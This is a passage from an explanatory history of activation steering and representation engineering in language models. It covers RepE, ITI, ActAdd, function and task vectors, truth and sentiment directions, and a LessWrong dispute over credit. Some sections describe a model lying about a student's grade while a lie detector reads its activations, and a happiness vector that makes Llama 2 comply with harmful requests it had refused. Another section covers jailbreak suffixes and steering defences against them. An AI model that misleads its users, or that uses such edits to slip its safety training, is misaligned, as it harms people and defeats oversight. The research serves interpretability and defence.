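### A programme modelled on neuroscience

ITI addresses one specific problem, but in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out to define a whole area of research. The paper applies one set of tools to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias, memorised text and other topics. It has 21 authors, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

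Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a network from its smallest parts by looking for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that together carry out a step of a computation. They think this takes too much manual work and doubt that circuits could fully explain a large network, even in principle. They propose working from the top down by starting with a concept such as honesty, finding the pattern of activity that goes with it across many neurons, and studying that pattern directly.

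Zou and colleagues take their model for this from cognitive neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two ways of explaining thought in a 2021 paper. On the Sherringtonian view, thought results from connections between individual neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, thought should be studied through spaces of representations, which the brain realises as patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues identify mechanistic interpretability with the Sherringtonian view and RepE with the Hopfieldian view.

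One of Zou and colleagues' arguments against a purely circuit-based account is that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This is fairly weak evidence, because layers that add small updates to a running total could be partly redundant and still contain circuits. The experiments don't depend on this argument, since a vector can change a model's behaviour whichever view of the brain is right. Zou and colleagues want both kinds of research to continue.

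Neuroscience shaped the vocabulary of *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*. The paper calls its method for finding directions Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) and each use of it a scan. The Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, also titled *Representation Engineering*, compares the method to watching a brain in an MRI machine.

RepE has two parts, reading and control. Reading finds a direction for a concept and uses it to monitor the model, while control changes the activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the field in the same two steps.

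### Reading a concept

A LAT scan begins with a template that prompts the model to consider the concept. For truthfulness, the template contains a question, an answer, and an instruction to consider how truthful the answer is, and it ends with the words "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researchers save the activations at the last token, where the model must make a judgement. In a test on how pleasant various scenarios were, accuracy fell sharply when they showed the model the scenarios without a template.

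Honesty needs a different experimental design because it is a behaviour of the model, which Zou and colleagues call a function. They gave a chat model true statements to make, instructing it to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a dishonest person in the other. They saved activations at every token of each statement, reasoning that the model has to keep up the behaviour with each new token.

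The next step is to find a direction in the saved activations. The researchers subtract the activation under one instruction from the activation under the other, and reverse the sign of every second difference:

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation under the honest instruction and hᵢ⁻ the activation under the dishonest one. PCA then finds the vector v of length one that makes this sum as large as possible:

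Σᵢ (dᵢ · v)²

They call v the reading vector. They reverse the signs of half the differences because PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, that average would be the direction the researchers want, and PCA would remove it. Reversing half the differences brings the average close to zero.

This also shows how PCA relates to a difference in means. Let m be the average of the differences before any reversal. The average of (dᵢ · v)² is then

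(m · v)² + the variance of the differences along v.

If the two activations in each pair differ mainly in honesty, the first term dominates and v points almost the same way as m. If something else varies a lot from pair to pair, such as the subject of the statements, PCA may capture that variation instead. The method therefore works best when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept.

The score for a new activation is its dot product with v, which is large and positive when the activation points in the same direction as v. A scan typically needs only 5 to 128 examples.

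The procedure is only partly unsupervised. Zou and colleagues use the term because the procedure needs no labels marking which answers are true. But PCA does not determine the sign of the vector, so they need some labelled examples to decide whether v or −v means "honest", and more to choose the layer. In the honesty experiment, the instructions also act as labels, since the researchers know which instruction each run used.

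### A lie detector and its false alarms

The honesty vector distinguished honest runs from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy on new examples. Zou and colleagues also tested whether it would work when nobody had told the model to lie. They built a lie detector that summed the scores over the middle 20 layers, and tried it on a 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna that its maker had tuned to refuse less.

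In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D− and has thrown out the gradebook, and the teacher asks what grade to record. The model answered D− and the detector registered only mild signs of dishonesty, though the model's probabilities were about 40% for D, 37% for C and 11% each for A and B. When the prompt added that the student could not afford a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly.

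But the detector also responded when the model answered honestly and mentioned that lying would be tempting. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. The vectors therefore seem to track the topic of lying or violence as well as the behaviour. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a fuller evaluation to later work.

"Representation Engineering" used a truthfulness vector to choose answers in MC1, the hardest multiple-choice task in the TruthfulQA benchmark. The standard method adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer and marks the model right if the correct answer has the highest total. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9% by that method. It scored between 65.9% and 69.8% when the vector chose the answers, depending on which small set of examples was used to find the vector. The paper concludes that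 the model often knowingly gives answers that it represents as false, and calls this dishonesty.

The scoring method may be a simpler explanation for most of the gap. Standard scoring measures which answer is the most likely piece of text, and a popular misconception can be likely text without the model asserting it. Zou and colleagues also asked the same 70B model directly how truthful each answer was, on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". It scored 59.2%, which closed most of the gap. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% with direct questions and between 49.6% and 54.2% with the truthfulness vectors.

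### Directions that read well but steer badly

Hernandez, Li and Andreas had rejected probe directions because they might not affect a model's output. Zou and colleagues tested whether such directions do. They compared five ways of finding a direction for utility (how pleasant a situation is for the person in it) in the 13B Llama 2 chat model. They used each direction to classify scenarios, added and subtracted it while the model continued a story, and removed it to see whether classification got worse.

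Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, gave the most accurate classifier, but adding its direction changed the stories little or not at all. The difference in means did best overall across the three tests, and PCA also did well in all of them. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love", as in ActAdd, gave a direction that classified and steered well, but removing it barely reduced accuracy, so the model must also represent utility in other ways.

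This was one concept in one model, and researchers still use logistic regression. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a later project on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, takes its honesty direction from a logistic regression classifier. Researchers can also use the classifier's boundary between honest and dishonest activations to decide when to intervene.

### Three ways to control a model

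The simplest kind of control adds the reading vector to the activations. In a demonstration, Zou and colleagues asked a model for a fact about the world, and it answered that the highest mountain is Mount Everest. When they subtracted the honesty vector, it said that the highest mountain was in the United States. When they added the vector to a model prompted to lie, it gave a true answer.

A reading vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues thought this might limit it, so they also tried a contrast vector, which they compute afresh for each input x:

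v(x) = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the input with an instruction to answer truthfully, and x⁻ is the same input with an instruction to answer untruthfully. For the 13B model, they added a quarter of this difference at each of ten layers, starting from the lowest. They recomputed the contrast at each layer because a change at a lower layer alters the activations at higher ones. This takes more than three times the usual computation for each answer.

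The third kind of control, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), moves that cost into training. It attaches small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, to the model's attention weights. Training adjusts the adapters until the model's activations on the plain input come close to a target:

h(x) + 5v(x)

The target is what the frozen model would produce with five times the contrast vector added. Training took at most 80 steps, with 16 examples per step. The adapters can then be merged into the model's weights, so the controlled model takes no more compute to run than the original. LoRRA is part of RepE, but it is not strictly activation steering because it changes the weights.

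### The 18.1-point gain

Zou and colleagues compared these methods on MC1. They used general instructions rather than TruthfulQA questions to find their reading vectors and train LoRRA, which makes this a fairer test than one where the directions come from the benchmark itself. The ActAdd row shows results for their own variant, which subtracts activations at the last token of the two instructions and did better than the original method.

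| Control | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| ActAdd variant | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of 18.1 percentage points over zero-shot accuracy, where the model sees no worked examples. This gain is for the 13B model, which scored 54.0% with the contrast vector and 35.9% zero-shot. The same model scored 50.3% when asked directly to rate each answer, and the contrast vector's gain over that score is 3.7 points. The method's advantage is clearer on the smaller model, where direct questions raised the score only to 32.2% and the contrast vector raised it to 47.9%.

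Most of the improvement also depends on computing a new vector for every question. The fixed reading vector, the closest to the other groups' methods, added 3.1 points on the 7B model and 6.5 on the 13B. Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be truthful did not raise its standard score. The contrast vector uses much the same instruction together with its opposite, and the difference between the two seems to improve the score even though the instruction alone did not.

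These results are on a different scale from ITI's best-known ones, because ITI's doubling of Alpaca's score was measured on answers the model wrote itself. On multiple-choice questions, ITI raised Alpaca from 27.8% to 31.9% and LLaMA-7B only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The two studies used different models, so their scores can't be compared directly, but fixed vectors brought only limited gains on multiple-choice questions in both.

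### Emotion, jailbreaks and memorised text

Much of the paper applies the same tools to other concepts, including emotion. Meta had trained the 13B Llama 2 chat model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused all the ones Zou and colleagues tried. When they added a happiness vector, it complied with every request. A sadness vector had no such effect. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can evidently undo some of its safety training without changing its weights.

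They also used control to strengthen Vicuna-13B's refusals against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. When one attack appended a string of apparent nonsense to harmful requests, the model refused only 16% of them. Its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, so the attack had not stopped the model from detecting harmful requests.

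Always adding the harmfulness vector raised refusals to 81%. The drawback is that it can make harmless requests look harmful too. With no attack, the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 94% to 86%. Zou and colleagues therefore tried a conditional rule:

h′ = h + sign(h · v) v

The sign is +1 when the activation already leans towards "harmful" and −1 when it leans the other way, so the rule pushes the activation further in the direction it already leans. Refusals under the attack reached 83%, and with no attack the model followed 88% of harmless requests. The conditional rule was slightly better on both measures.

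For memorised text, they found a direction that separates famous quotations from invented ones and subtracted it from the activations of the base version of Llama 2 13B. The share of famous quotations that the model completed word for word fell from 89% to 48%. Subtracting a direction found from the opening lines of famous books lowered it further, to 38%. Adding the directions, or subtracting versions with their numbers shuffled, had much less effect. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the vector removed little of its general knowledge.

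Zou and colleagues repeated an attempt by Turner's group to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They had the 13B Llama 2 chat model write sentences about the tower being in Paris, replaced "Paris" with "Rome" to make the contrasting set, and used LAT to find a direction. The steered model said the tower was in Rome but still placed the Louvre in Paris. They give sample answers but no success rate.

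## Parallel results from studies of in-context learning, truth and sentiment

In October and November 2023, five more groups used vectors to change what language models do, mostly while studying other questions. Three were working on in-context learning, and the other two were investigating whether a model represents truth or sentiment as a single direction.

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow".

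### Function vectors

At Northeastern University, Todd and colleagues asked whether any of a model's activations encode the task it is performing. They gave GPT-J prompts that listed words with their opposites and ended in a new word. They averaged the activations at the last token, then added this average to the model's activations on prompts without examples. At layer 12, this made GPT-J produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The experiment is a simple form of activation steering, though unlike CAA it doesn't subtract activations from contrasting prompts.

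To find a better vector, they looked at the attention heads, because these are the parts that move information from the examples to the last token. They measured how much each head contributes to the answer:

1. Average the head's output at the last token over many prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace this one head's output with its average from step 1.
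4. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

They averaged the rise over all their tasks and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J they kept 10 of 448. The function vector for a task t is the sum of the average outputs of those heads:

v_t = Σ ā_t(head)

They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

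| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These scores cover only the words the model got right when it saw ten proper examples, so they measure how much of in-context learning the vector recovers. They are also averages, and results varied widely between tasks. Without examples, GPT-J reached 83% on capital cities but only 20% on past tenses.

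At layer 9 of GPT-J, the simple average of activations scored 9.5% without examples, far below the function vector's 57.5%. Some of that gap comes from the choice of layer, since Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues got 29.2% from the simple average at layer 15 in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They raised this to 45.7% by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary text, which removes an offset that all activations share. Their paper came out that December and treats function vectors as a kind of activation steering, so they connected the two lines of work within about two months.

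Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After an opening such as "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Todd and colleagues also combined vectors for different tasks. They added the vector for copying the last item in a list to the one for naming the capital of the first item, then subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples of that task. Other combinations failed, including the one for translating the last word into French, which scored 6%.

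The arithmetic resembles that of word vectors, but a function vector can't just be an offset between words. An offset that leads from "big" to "small" would lead even further from "big" when added to "small", whereas the antonym vector works in both directions. Adding the vectors in late layers also had almost no effect, which suggests that they start a computation that later layers have to carry out.

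### Task vectors and a worked example

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a prompt containing examples of a rule and a new word in two steps. The early layers compress the examples into one vector that represents the rule, and the later layers apply the rule to the new word. To test this, they extracted the vector from a prompt with an irrelevant word in place of the new one, so that the vector could not depend on the new word.

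Suppose the task is antonyms and the new word is "happy". The steps are from the paper, but the example words below are only illustrations.

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, tall → short, plum →" and save the activation at the last arrow after some middle layer L. This is the task vector θ.
2. Start a new run on "happy →", without any examples.
3. At layer L, replace the activation at the arrow with θ and let the remaining layers run.

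The remaining layers get the rule from the activation at the arrow. They can still get the word "happy" through attention, because the activations at that word's position are unchanged. If θ carries the rule, the model should answer "sad". In LLaMA-13B, this procedure produced the right antonym for 74% of words, compared with 19% without the vector and 80% with real examples in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues later added their vector at the same place, giving h′ = h + v instead of h′ = θ. This keeps what the model had already computed at that token, which replacement discards. GPT-J got 48.2% of antonyms right with the antonym function vector added, though on a different set of words and with a different prompt format.

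Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the task vectors preserved 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. The vectors did worst on translation out of English in the smaller models. Pythia-2.8B correctly translated 76% of words into Spanish when given examples, but only 26% with the task vector.

In another test, the researchers prompted the model with examples of one task but inserted the vector for another. When the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet, the model normally continued the pattern with 92% accuracy. With the vector for capital letters inserted, it capitalised the letter 77% of the time instead.

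### In-context vectors

In November, Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in-context vectors, which also replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Their aim was closer to that of the steering groups, since the paper's title describes making in-context learning more controllable through "latent space steering".

The difference in aim affects which tasks each kind of vector does well on. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) reports that function vectors were more accurate on every task with a definite answer, while in-context vectors did better on both tasks that concerned the style or behaviour of the text. In one of these, changing the sentiment of a text, function vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction. Whether in-context vectors worked at all depended heavily on which examples the researchers used to make them.

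### Why one vector can replace the examples, and when it can't

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how a model forms or uses a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a weighted combination of the examples and acts like a single representative example. One example can't specify a rule that treats many independent features of the input differently (a high-rank mapping, in linear algebra), so this explanation predicts that task vectors will fail on such rules, and they do.

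Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give a mathematical reason for averaging. An instruction changes the output of a model's attention step by a different amount δᵢ at each token. The single vector with the smallest total squared error against all these changes is their mean:

δ = (1/n) Σ δᵢ

Subtracting and averaging therefore gives the best constant vector to substitute for an instruction, but even that vector may be a poor substitute. The researchers combined such vectors with changes to the weights of a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B. The patched model added and multiplied as well as it did with the instruction, but its accuracy on capital cities was 47.6%, compared with 79.0% with the instruction.

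*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data developed task vectors on their own if they had enough capacity and the prompts had a suitable format. In larger models, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes most in-context learning to the heads that produce function vectors. Many researchers had previously credited induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

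The vectors are less dependable than the first results suggested. In *Steering off Course* (2025), the accuracy of both task vectors and function vectors varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, while the accuracy of function vectors followed almost no pattern. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) concludes that the two methods extract similar information, mostly at the colon just before the answer, but reports no success transferring tasks with function vectors in the Gemma 3 models.

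Todd and colleagues called function vectors robust to changes in the prompt, partly because they still worked in 20 other prompt templates. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) qualifies this claim. Vectors made from French prompts also pushed the larger models towards answering in French, and vectors made from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. Vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so the vectors seem to carry a general signal for foreign languages. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) similarly found that, in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a vector made from translations into one language also helped with translation into others.

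### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how LLaMA-13B represents simple factual statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They worried that earlier probes had detected something that only correlates with truth, so they used uncontroversial statements on several unrelated subjects. They took the activation at each statement's full stop and subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones to get a direction, θ.

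Their paper also suggests why logistic regression can find a direction that classifies well but steers badly, as Zou and colleagues had observed. Suppose the model represents an irrelevant feature along a direction that overlaps with the one for truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction to keep that feature from interfering with the classification. This improves accuracy, but the direction no longer matches the one the model uses for truth. A difference in means avoids this tilt when the irrelevant feature varies independently of truth.

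Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers could classify statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy. But the truth direction for statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark think each set mixes truth with other features, and they got better directions by using statements and their negations together.

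To test whether the direction affects the model's output, they showed it five statements labelled true or false and asked it to label a sixth. They added or subtracted a multiple of the direction vector, θ, at layer 10, only at the last word and full stop of the sixth statement. When the statement was true, subtracting the vector moved the model's average answer from "true" with 77% probability to "false" with 89%. Directions from logistic regression had much weaker effects on true statements. Changing the activations at other statements in the prompt had no effect, so the vector does not simply make the model more inclined to say "true". The vector may still represent what people commonly believe rather than what is true, because the statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish the two.

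### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for sentiment, using film reviews made by filling a template with either positive or negative words. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, logistic regression and the difference in means gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical).

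They then took pairs of phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the part of the activation that lay along the sentiment direction. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this reversed the model's judgement in about 17% of cases, whether the direction came from logistic regression or the difference in means. In the work on truth, the two methods had not performed equally well. Little besides sentiment varies in reviews made from a template, so other features probably tilted the logistic regression direction less. Swapping along a direction that gradient descent had optimised for this purpose reversed 53.5% of judgements.

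They also removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and tested it on reviews it had classified perfectly. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model stores a summary of the preceding text at punctuation.

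Finally, they steered the model by adding larger and larger negative multiples of the direction while it continued a glowing film review. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

### What the first versions say about one another

Tigges and colleagues say their steering test uses activation addition, and cite Turner's group for it. They also cite the truth paper and compare their approach to RepE. Their evidence about sentiment is new, but their steering test builds on earlier work.

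Marks and Tegmark built on ITI. They named their "mass-mean" probe after ITI's intervention and thank Oam Patel, who co-wrote the ITI paper, for his suggestions. They also thank David Bau, who co-wrote the function-vector paper, for advice on their intervention experiments. Bau and Marks were both at Northeastern, so the truth and function-vector papers are also connected, though they address different questions.

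Function vectors and task vectors are a much clearer case of independent discovery. The preprints appeared about a day apart, which left no time for either group to read the other's paper and then run its own experiments on several models. The first version of the function-vector paper doesn't discuss Hendel and colleagues' work in its related work. Hendel and colleagues name only one concurrent study of a similar phenomenon, a May 2023 paper by Jack Merullo and colleagues on word-vector arithmetic inside language models. The task-vector paper also appeared at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, so reviewers had almost certainly seen it before either preprint was public. The two groups' methods also differ. By comparison, the ITI and RepE groups could both have read Turner's forum post on GPT-2-XL before they published.

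The evidence that Todd's and Hendel's groups were unaware of activation steering in general is weaker. Neither paper discusses the steering methods of 2022 and 2023 among its related work, but this doesn't show that the researchers had never heard of them. In August 2023, Bau and Arnab Sen Sharma, who both worked on the function-vector paper, had published a paper with two of REMEDI's authors and one of ITI's on how models store facts. Both groups also cite Merullo's paper and earlier work on replacing activations to locate facts in a model. The two groups probably reached their result independently of each other, but they started from many of the same tools.

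## What dates, citations and comments show about independence

The preprints on function vectors and task vectors appeared about a day apart, which makes borrowing very unlikely. The steering papers came out weeks or months apart and cite one another, so their independence is harder to judge. Much of the evidence comes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people worried about the risks of advanced AI post and debate research. Turner's group published there first.

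### ITI and the post that preceded it by 24 days

Turner's group posted its GPT-2-XL results on 13 May 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues released the first version of *Inference-Time Intervention* on 6 June. It cites the post once, alongside the 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, as previous work that used steering vectors to change the style of a model's text.

A citation proves that the authors knew of a work by the time they finished writing, but not that it gave them the idea, since authors often add references in the last days of a project. The 24-day gap doesn't show whether the idea was independent either. The first version covers three models, probes on all 1,024 attention heads of LLaMA-7B, a comparison of several kinds of direction, a fine-tuning baseline and tests on two other sets of questions. That is a lot of work for 24 days, but a team with its code ready could perhaps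 have done it.

NeurIPS, which accepted the ITI paper, closed submissions on 17 May 2023, four days after the forum post. The submitted version may have contained less than the June preprint, which lacks the MMLU test included in later versions. Even so, Li and colleagues almost certainly had their main results before they could read the post on steering GPT-2-XL.

Turner and colleagues also regarded the work as independent, writing in their August preprint on ActAdd that ITI "independently developed a similar method". They had no direct view of the work at Harvard, and researchers sometimes write such sentences out of courtesy. But they gave up some credit by writing this. Their work was public first and the Harvard group had cited it, so they could easily have presented ITI as a follow-up. Earlier that summer, in the forum post *Open problems in activation engineering*, they had said only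 that ITI "complemented" their results. Li and colleagues make no claim of independence in the first version of their paper.

Neither group says when its project began. Both thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two well-known researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for discussions or feedback, so the groups were not isolated from each other. Either man could have told one group about the other's work, but there is no evidence that he did. Li and colleagues also cite a 2022 post from the Alignment Forum, so at least some of them read the site, where the maze results had been public since March. They don't cite the maze post, and there is no other sign that it influenced them.

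### The route from Othello to ITI

Li's group had its own reasons to try editing activations, since it had already done so in an earlier paper on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of previous moves. The model's input never included a picture of the board, but probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Three of Li's co-authors on that paper, Fernanda Viégas, Hanspeter Pfister and Martin Wattenberg, also worked on ITI.

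*Inference-Time Intervention* cites this Othello work and REMEDI as earlier examples of "activation editing", and describes its own method, which targets individual attention heads, as more fine-grained. It traces the general idea of perturbing activations back to the Plug and Play Language Model.

The interest in truth came from another source, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues had published in December 2022. CCS finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Li and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether such directions influence a model's answers, and they designed ITI partly to find out. In their tests, the CCS direction raised LLaMA-7B's share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 33.4%, while their own difference-in-means direction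 raised it to 42.3%.

This background explains ITI's use of probes and labelled answers, neither of which is part of the GPT-2-XL post's method. At most, Li and colleagues could have taken from the post the idea of adding a fixed vector computed without gradient descent. Their vocabulary also suggests that they worked independently. They call their operation a "mass mean shift" and put "steering" in quotation marks when they describe other people's vectors.

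### The route from the maze to ActAdd

Turner's group arrived at the same kind of addition through work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The group used a maze-solving network with 3.7 million parameters. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese, but adding the vector had little effect.

They then made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led further into the top-right corner. Unlike with the previous vector, adding this one drew the mouse towards the corner, while subtracting it had little effect. The researchers could apply both vectors at once, and vectors made in one maze often worked in others.

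The "Love" minus "Hate" example in GPT-2-XL uses the same method, with a pair of prompts in place of a pair of mazes. The group at first used the same name for both, "algebraic value editing", but dropped it because it seemed to overstate what the technique could do. The move to language models was public before 13 May, since people could already bet on its results on Manifold, a prediction-market site. The GPT-2-XL post settles those bets in an appendix.

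The LessWrong profile of Turner's co-author Lisa Thiergart (lisathiergart) lists, in order, the top-right vector, GPT-2-XL, the open problems, the ActAdd preprint and the academic paper on mazes. *gpt2 steering paper announcement* describes the preprint as a write-up of the forum work with a few systematic tests added. The May post and the August preprint therefore count as one discovery, and May is the date to use when judging independence.

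The two routes are connected. In its literature review, Turner's group cites Nanda's follow-up to Li's Othello paper, a post in which Nanda changed an Othello model's moves by adding and subtracting directions found by linear probes. Turner's group counts this experiment as a case of activation addition with learned vectors. Turner's group therefore knew of work that built on Li's, just as Li's group knew of the GPT-2-XL post.

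Related ideas had also appeared on the forum before either group published its steering results. A December 2022 post discussed causal directions in a language model's activations, meaning directions along which a change alters the output. Li and colleagues don't cite it. The post makes it harder to claim that any of these groups started from nothing, even if none of them used it.

### How much ActAdd owed to the 2022 vectors

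In the GPT-2-XL post, Turner's group acknowledges that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. The group claims only to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vectors. It describes the results in Subramani and colleagues' paper as highly similar to its own in many ways. In the August preprint, Turner and colleagues credit that paper and REMEDI with pioneering activation engineering.

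Generous credit to an earlier paper doesn't show that researchers learned from it, because they often find the closest earlier work only when they write their literature review. The maze work by Turner's group doesn't look like an adaptation of the 2022 method, which searches for a vector that produces a chosen output. But the 2022 paper had been public for about ten months when the maze results appeared, and the GPT-2-XL post uses its term, "steering vector". The group may have reinvented vector addition while working on the maze and found the 2022 paper later, but nothing in the record proves it.

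Forum posts are also awkward evidence because their authors can revise them. Turner reorganised the review of related work after readers complained about it, and a note dated 21 June 2023 explains the change of name. Today's text therefore isn't reliable evidence of what the group knew on 13 May, but readers' comments help show what the original said. One reader initially thought the review cited only two papers, because a break in the formatting seemed to end it early. Another replied by quoting the last sentence before the break, which ends the passage on REMEDI. The passage on Subramani and colleagues comes just before that one, so the credit to the 2022 vectors was evidently there from the start.

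### The dispute over task arithmetic

The complaint about related work grew into an argument over whether activation addition was new. Thomas Kwa, a commenter on the post, had called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. Another user, Dan H, asked how it differed from existing research. His side of the exchange and the names of several people who replied are on the Alignment Forum page *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*.

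Dan H had looked for a comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a paper that Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had posted in December 2022. He eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote. Task arithmetic starts with a model's original weights, θ₀, and its weights after fine-tuning on some task, θ₁. The difference is a vector for the task:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding a multiple of it to the original weights gives a new model:

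θ′ = θ₀ + λτ

A positive λ strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and a negative λ weakens it. To make a model less toxic, for instance, a researcher can fine-tune a copy on toxic text and subtract the resulting vector. (These task vectors are made of weights and are unrelated to the ones Hendel and colleagues later found in activations.)

Like ActAdd, task arithmetic takes the difference between two states of a network and adds a multiple of it. Turner replied that task vectors require fine-tuning, while his group's vectors do not. In a paragraph he added to the post, he called task arithmetic a "dual" version of activation addition that acts on weights instead of activations. He also pointed out that he had praised the paper in the original maze post. His group therefore knew of task arithmetic by March 2023, though nobody has said whether it prompted the cheese vector.

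Another commenter defended the distinction because task arithmetic needs many backward passes over a large amount of data. Dan H accepted that activation addition was more efficient and asked whether it performed as well. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) agreed that a reviewer could sensibly ask for a direct comparison of the two methods, for example at reducing toxicity. The August preprint doesn't include one.

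Part of the dispute was about citation etiquette. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, counted around ten related works in the post and thought the coverage was adequate. Dan H conceded he had misread the formatting but still thought the most important comparison was too hard to find.

### Whether a forum post establishes priority

The argument about dates began over a different pair of works, when the commenter who had defended ActAdd on cost remarked that Schmidt and his co-authors were not the first to do arithmetic on weights. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the commenter said, had been combining models this way since October 2022. Dan H answered that papers take months to write, so the order of release doesn't show who had the idea first. He said the usual standard is the date on which a paper of normal length first appears on arXiv, the preprint server. Otherwise,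 he argued, researchers would rush out fragments to claim ideas before studying them carefully.

Raymond Arnold, another member of the LessWrong team, saw posting there as closer to submitting a paper to a journal than to publishing one. On that view, readers who point out missing references act as reviewers.

Dan H's rule would put ITI ahead of ActAdd, even though ActAdd's forum post came earlier. The rule has some merit for assigning credit, since it rewards careful work, but it doesn't help judge independence. A researcher can pick up an idea from a post as easily as from a preprint, so the relevant date is when others could first read about the idea.

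Academics treated the posts as citable. Li and colleagues cited the GPT-2-XL post within 24 days of its publication, and the RepE paper cites four of the group's posts as well as the preprint.

### A well-explored idea in a new setting

The most thorough criticism came from the user jsteinhardt, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of the CCS paper. He first assumed, without being sure, that the post described essentially the same thing as task arithmetic. In a longer comment, he said Dan H had focused too much on that one paper. He thought the closest precedents were in computer vision, where many researchers had altered images by adding vectors to activations. He also listed work on controlling generated text and on swapping activations or shifting them along probe directions.

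He regarded all of this as variations on one idea, controlling a model by modifying its activations or weights as it runs. He thought it mattered little whether a method changed activations or weights, or whether it learned a direction or found one by averaging, which he compared to a single step of gradient descent. He concluded that Turner's group had adapted "well-explored ideas" to a use that particularly interested the group. He objected that the post could mislead readers who didn't know the literature by describing activation additions as a new way of interacting with language models.

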